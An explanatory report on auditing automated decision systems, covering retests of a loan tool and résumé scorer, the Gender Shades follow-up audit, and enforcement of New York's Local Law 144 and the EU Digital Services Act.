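The auditor of the loan tool could not see the code, so the lender's engineers have to find out why monthly incomes changed the decisions. They can compare the data from two versions of one application at each stage, from the form to the final decision. The fault is probably at the first stage where the two differ but should not.

Suppose the engineers trace 45 of the 70 changed decisions to a program that failed to multiply monthly incomes by twelve. In the other 25, the income was correct. Some of those changes were noise, but the model was also receiving a field that recorded which format the applicant had chosen. If the lender fixes only the multiplication, the flip rate falls from 7% to about 2.5%. That is still 1.5 points above the 1% noise baseline, and the agreed limit was 1 point, so the lender also has to remove the field.

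### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the model | Fix the settings, or take the majority of several runs | Whether the system still identifies borderline cases |
| Input format | Convert every input to one form before scoring | Whether the conversion loses information |
| Order of candidates | Run both orders and accept only a result that holds in both | How often neither candidate wins |
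| Scores near the cut-off | Send them to a person | Whether two people reach the same decision |
| Inputs that contain different information | Accept one kind of input only | Whether customers follow the restriction |
| A cause that nobody can find or remove | Withdraw the system | What replaces it |

Human review of scores near a cut-off can greatly reduce contradictory automated decisions, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the résumé scorer's repeat scores for one applicant have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the cut-off is 65. If the applicant's scores average exactly 65, two runs give different outcomes half the time. If a recruiter reviews every score from 60 to 70, the scorer rejects this applicant on one run and advances them on the other, both without review, only about 0.5% of the time. But if all applicants' scores follow a bell curve centred on 65 with a standard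 deviation of 10, recruiters have to review 38% of applications. Recruiters may also disagree with one another, so the auditor should give some of the same applications to two recruiters.

Some faults cannot be fixed technically. Crystal gave the same people very different scores depending on whether it used their résumés or their LinkedIn profiles, and no setting would make the two sources contain the same information. The vendor could have told employers to use one source for everyone. If the scores had still been too inconsistent, the vendor would have had to stop selling them for hiring.

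### Retesting on new cases

The lender needs the auditor's test applications to find the cause of the failures, so it has had them for weeks by the time of the retest. A dishonest lender could store the right answer for each one. Even an honest lender can end up with a repair that works only on those applications, because engineers naturally keep adjusting a program until the known failures disappear.

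For example, the engineers might write a rule that treats any income below $10,000 as monthly. If nobody in the auditor's sample earned less than $10,000 a year or more than $10,000 a month, the rule would handle every old case correctly. But it would treat a part-time worker who earns $8,000 a year as earning $96,000. New applications, chosen in the same way but with extra low and high incomes, would expose the mistake.

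Retesting only the failed cases can show an improvement even when nobody has fixed anything. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants have an even chance of either result on each run, and the other 920 each get the same result every time. Two runs will disagree for about 40 applicants. If the auditor runs those 40 twice more, only about 20 will disagree, and the vendor could report that it had halved the number of disagreements.

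The old cases are still useful as a quick first check, because a repair that fails on them hasn't worked. But to close the finding, the auditor needs enough new cases. Suppose the lender's repair is perfect, so income format has no effect and only the 1% noise remains. The auditor runs 1,000 new applications in both formats and another 1,000 twice without changes, and requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to be below 1 percentage point. The repaired tool would pass only about 61% of the time. With 3,000 applications in each group, it would pass about 97% of the time.

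The auditor should also repeat the tests that the tool passed before, since a repair can cause new faults. The engineers could make the income format irrelevant by removing income from the model, so the retest should include applicants whose incomes actually change. The finding should then stay open until the lender has offered new decisions to the people it wrongly refused.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

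The best-known retest of commercial AI systems followed Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested three services that classified faces as male or female, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The services misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017, without company names, and published them with the names in February 2018.

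*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
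| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions. IBM did so 66 days after the auditors contacted it, and the other two took about 190 days. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

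Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they can't serve as a control group. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points then, it would have narrowed by more than IBM's, even though the auditors had never named Amazon. To measure the effect of naming companies, the auditors would have needed to test both named and unnamed companies before and after the report, then subtract the unnamed companies' improvement from that of the named ones. But there is other evidence that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the improvements were largest where the auditors had found the most errors.

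The retest also used the same photographs as the original audit. The auditors had not shared them, which made simple memorising difficult, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the collection. The new versions might therefore have performed better on those faces than on others.

IBM's retest of its own system shows why the auditor should do this work instead. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The auditors counted every answer, but IBM counted only those in which its system was at least 99% confident. Both figures may be correct, but only the auditors' figure can be compared with the original result.

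Amazon rejected the findings when they appeared in January 2019. It objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and had tested how well it classified faces, whereas police forces used it to match them. The first objection was easy to test by running the newer version. The second was fair, since an error rate on one task can't be assumed to hold for another. But the American standards agency NIST later tested 189 algorithms for matching faces and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

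### A change that follows an audit may have another cause

In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police for a time. Gender Shades had given critics much of their evidence, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racism and policing. The audit probably contributed, although it is hard to imagine all three companies acting in the same month without the protests.

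LASER, a police programme in Los Angeles, had ended in a similar way. It used a points system to decide whom the police should watch as "chronic offenders". In March 2019 an inspector general, who answers to a civilian commission and not to the police chief, reported that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently. The chief ended LASER the following month. The timing suggests that the review mattered, but campaigners had been fighting the programme for more than a year. The department had also suspended its list of chronic offenders in August 2018, and the review may have made that suspension permanent.

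An auditor who wants to claim credit for a change should look for evidence that would be unlikely if the audit had made no difference. A repair to the exact fault in the report is better evidence than a general improvement, and an internal vendor record that cites the finding is better still. The timing of a change alone proves little, because vendors update their systems all the time.

### New York's missing audits

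Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on their bias audits. It relies on job applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools, and on employers to fear bad publicity or a lawsuit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined applicant might.

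The study found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool, including those employers supplied afterwards. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both an audit and a notice.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have paid for an audit and kept the result private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this condition, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

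There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. One employer took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. So the rarity of low ratios in published audits is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Publication remained uncommon, and by November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues could find audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

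### An audit of the enforcer

DCWP, the city department in charge of the law, enforces it mainly by responding to complaints, so it will learn little if most complaints don't reach it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

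DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published of employers with audits, so neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

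DCWP agreed to 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but this count makes its response look better than it was. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more technical help with reviews. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. DCWP argued that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Its resources may be limited, but the lack of evidence is an unconvincing reason because the agency declined to do the work most likely to produce it.

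The agency has changed since then. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes his first initiatives, which concerned consumer fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP had more money and staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. These changes could greatly strengthen enforcement of the hiring law, but a new mayor and commissioner explain most of them better than the Comptroller's audit does.

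The city has been slow to act on another of the Comptroller's audits, which examined how city agencies govern their own use of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partially implemented the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations. The city had written definitions and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used, and without one an auditor can't know which systems nobody has tested.

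### Platforms that must answer their auditors

Under the Digital Services Act, if a large platform's audit is not wholly positive, the auditor makes recommendations and the platform has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" on what it will do. The platform may refuse a recommendation if it explains why and describes any other steps it has taken to fix the breach. Google (2025), for example, lists the measures it has taken or will take and gives its reasons for not implementing certain recommendations. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, summarises the requirement more simply, as a duty to take the measures needed to implement the recommendations.

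KPMG found remarks in every report in the first round, so this duty has applied very widely. Readers can compare each recommendation with the company's answer, which New York's law does not make possible.

The platform writes the implementation report, so a recommendation marked "implemented" is the company's own claim until someone tests it. In X's case, BDO lists the completeness and accuracy of that report among X's responsibilities, not the auditor's. The first independent check may be the next annual audit. A careful reader would therefore sort the recommendations into four groups: those a later audit confirmed, those the company only claims to have carried out, those it has promised to carry out, and those it refused.

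KPMG found that negative conclusions fell between the first two rounds. Many repairs may have worked, but a company can also turn a failure into a pass by changing its own benchmark instead of its conduct. To find out which happened, someone would have to follow each negative conclusion into the next year and check whether the auditor had applied the same test.

A company can also change its auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and some of its negative findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The DSA Observatory reports that X hired BDO instead of working towards FTI's recommendations. A company can have good reasons to change auditors, including independence, but a new auditor has to learn the system and may not pursue the old findings. Google kept EY for its second audit, which makes it easier to follow up findings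 but gives EY more reason to keep its client happy. The rules could address both problems by letting companies change auditors but requiring the new auditor to report on every open finding.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier, before X's first audit report existed, so the audit did not start the case.

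### Publicity, buyers, regulators and courts

Publicity can get companies to improve their systems quickly without any legal power, as Gender Shades showed. Gender Shades named several competitors at once, which helped because each could see that the others might improve first. Its finding was also easy to explain. A small vendor whose scores change with the file format would probably attract much less attention. Publicity also does little to make a company compensate anyone.

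Buyers have more control over obscure products. An employer can make payment depend on a successful retest, or refuse to renew the contract. But buyers may avoid the problem instead. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. That protects applicants in New York from a faulty tool but doesn't fix it for applicants elsewhere.

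A regulator can order a repair, demand records and return a year later to check. Of the four, only a regulator can routinely follow every finding until it is resolved, but it needs staff who look for faults without waiting for complaints, because legal penalties alone are not enough. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, yet most of the employers in the study had little reason to expect an inspection.

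Courts can compensate people and impose much larger costs, but the threat of a lawsuit also discourages companies from publishing unfavourable audits. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and its lawyers may decide that breaking the disclosure law is cheaper than facing that claim. California's SB 813, by contrast, lets developers use certain audits as evidence in their defence. If companies can use favourable audits in court and hide unfavourable ones, the published audits will make AI systems look better than they are.

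A possible remedy is to reduce penalties for companies that promptly publish a fault and repair it by a fixed date. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal agency has offered such protection to employers that publish their bias audits. The protection should cover fines but not compensation, because a person who lost a job or a loan to a faulty system has the same claim whether or not the company disclosed the fault. The protection should also end if the system fails its retest.
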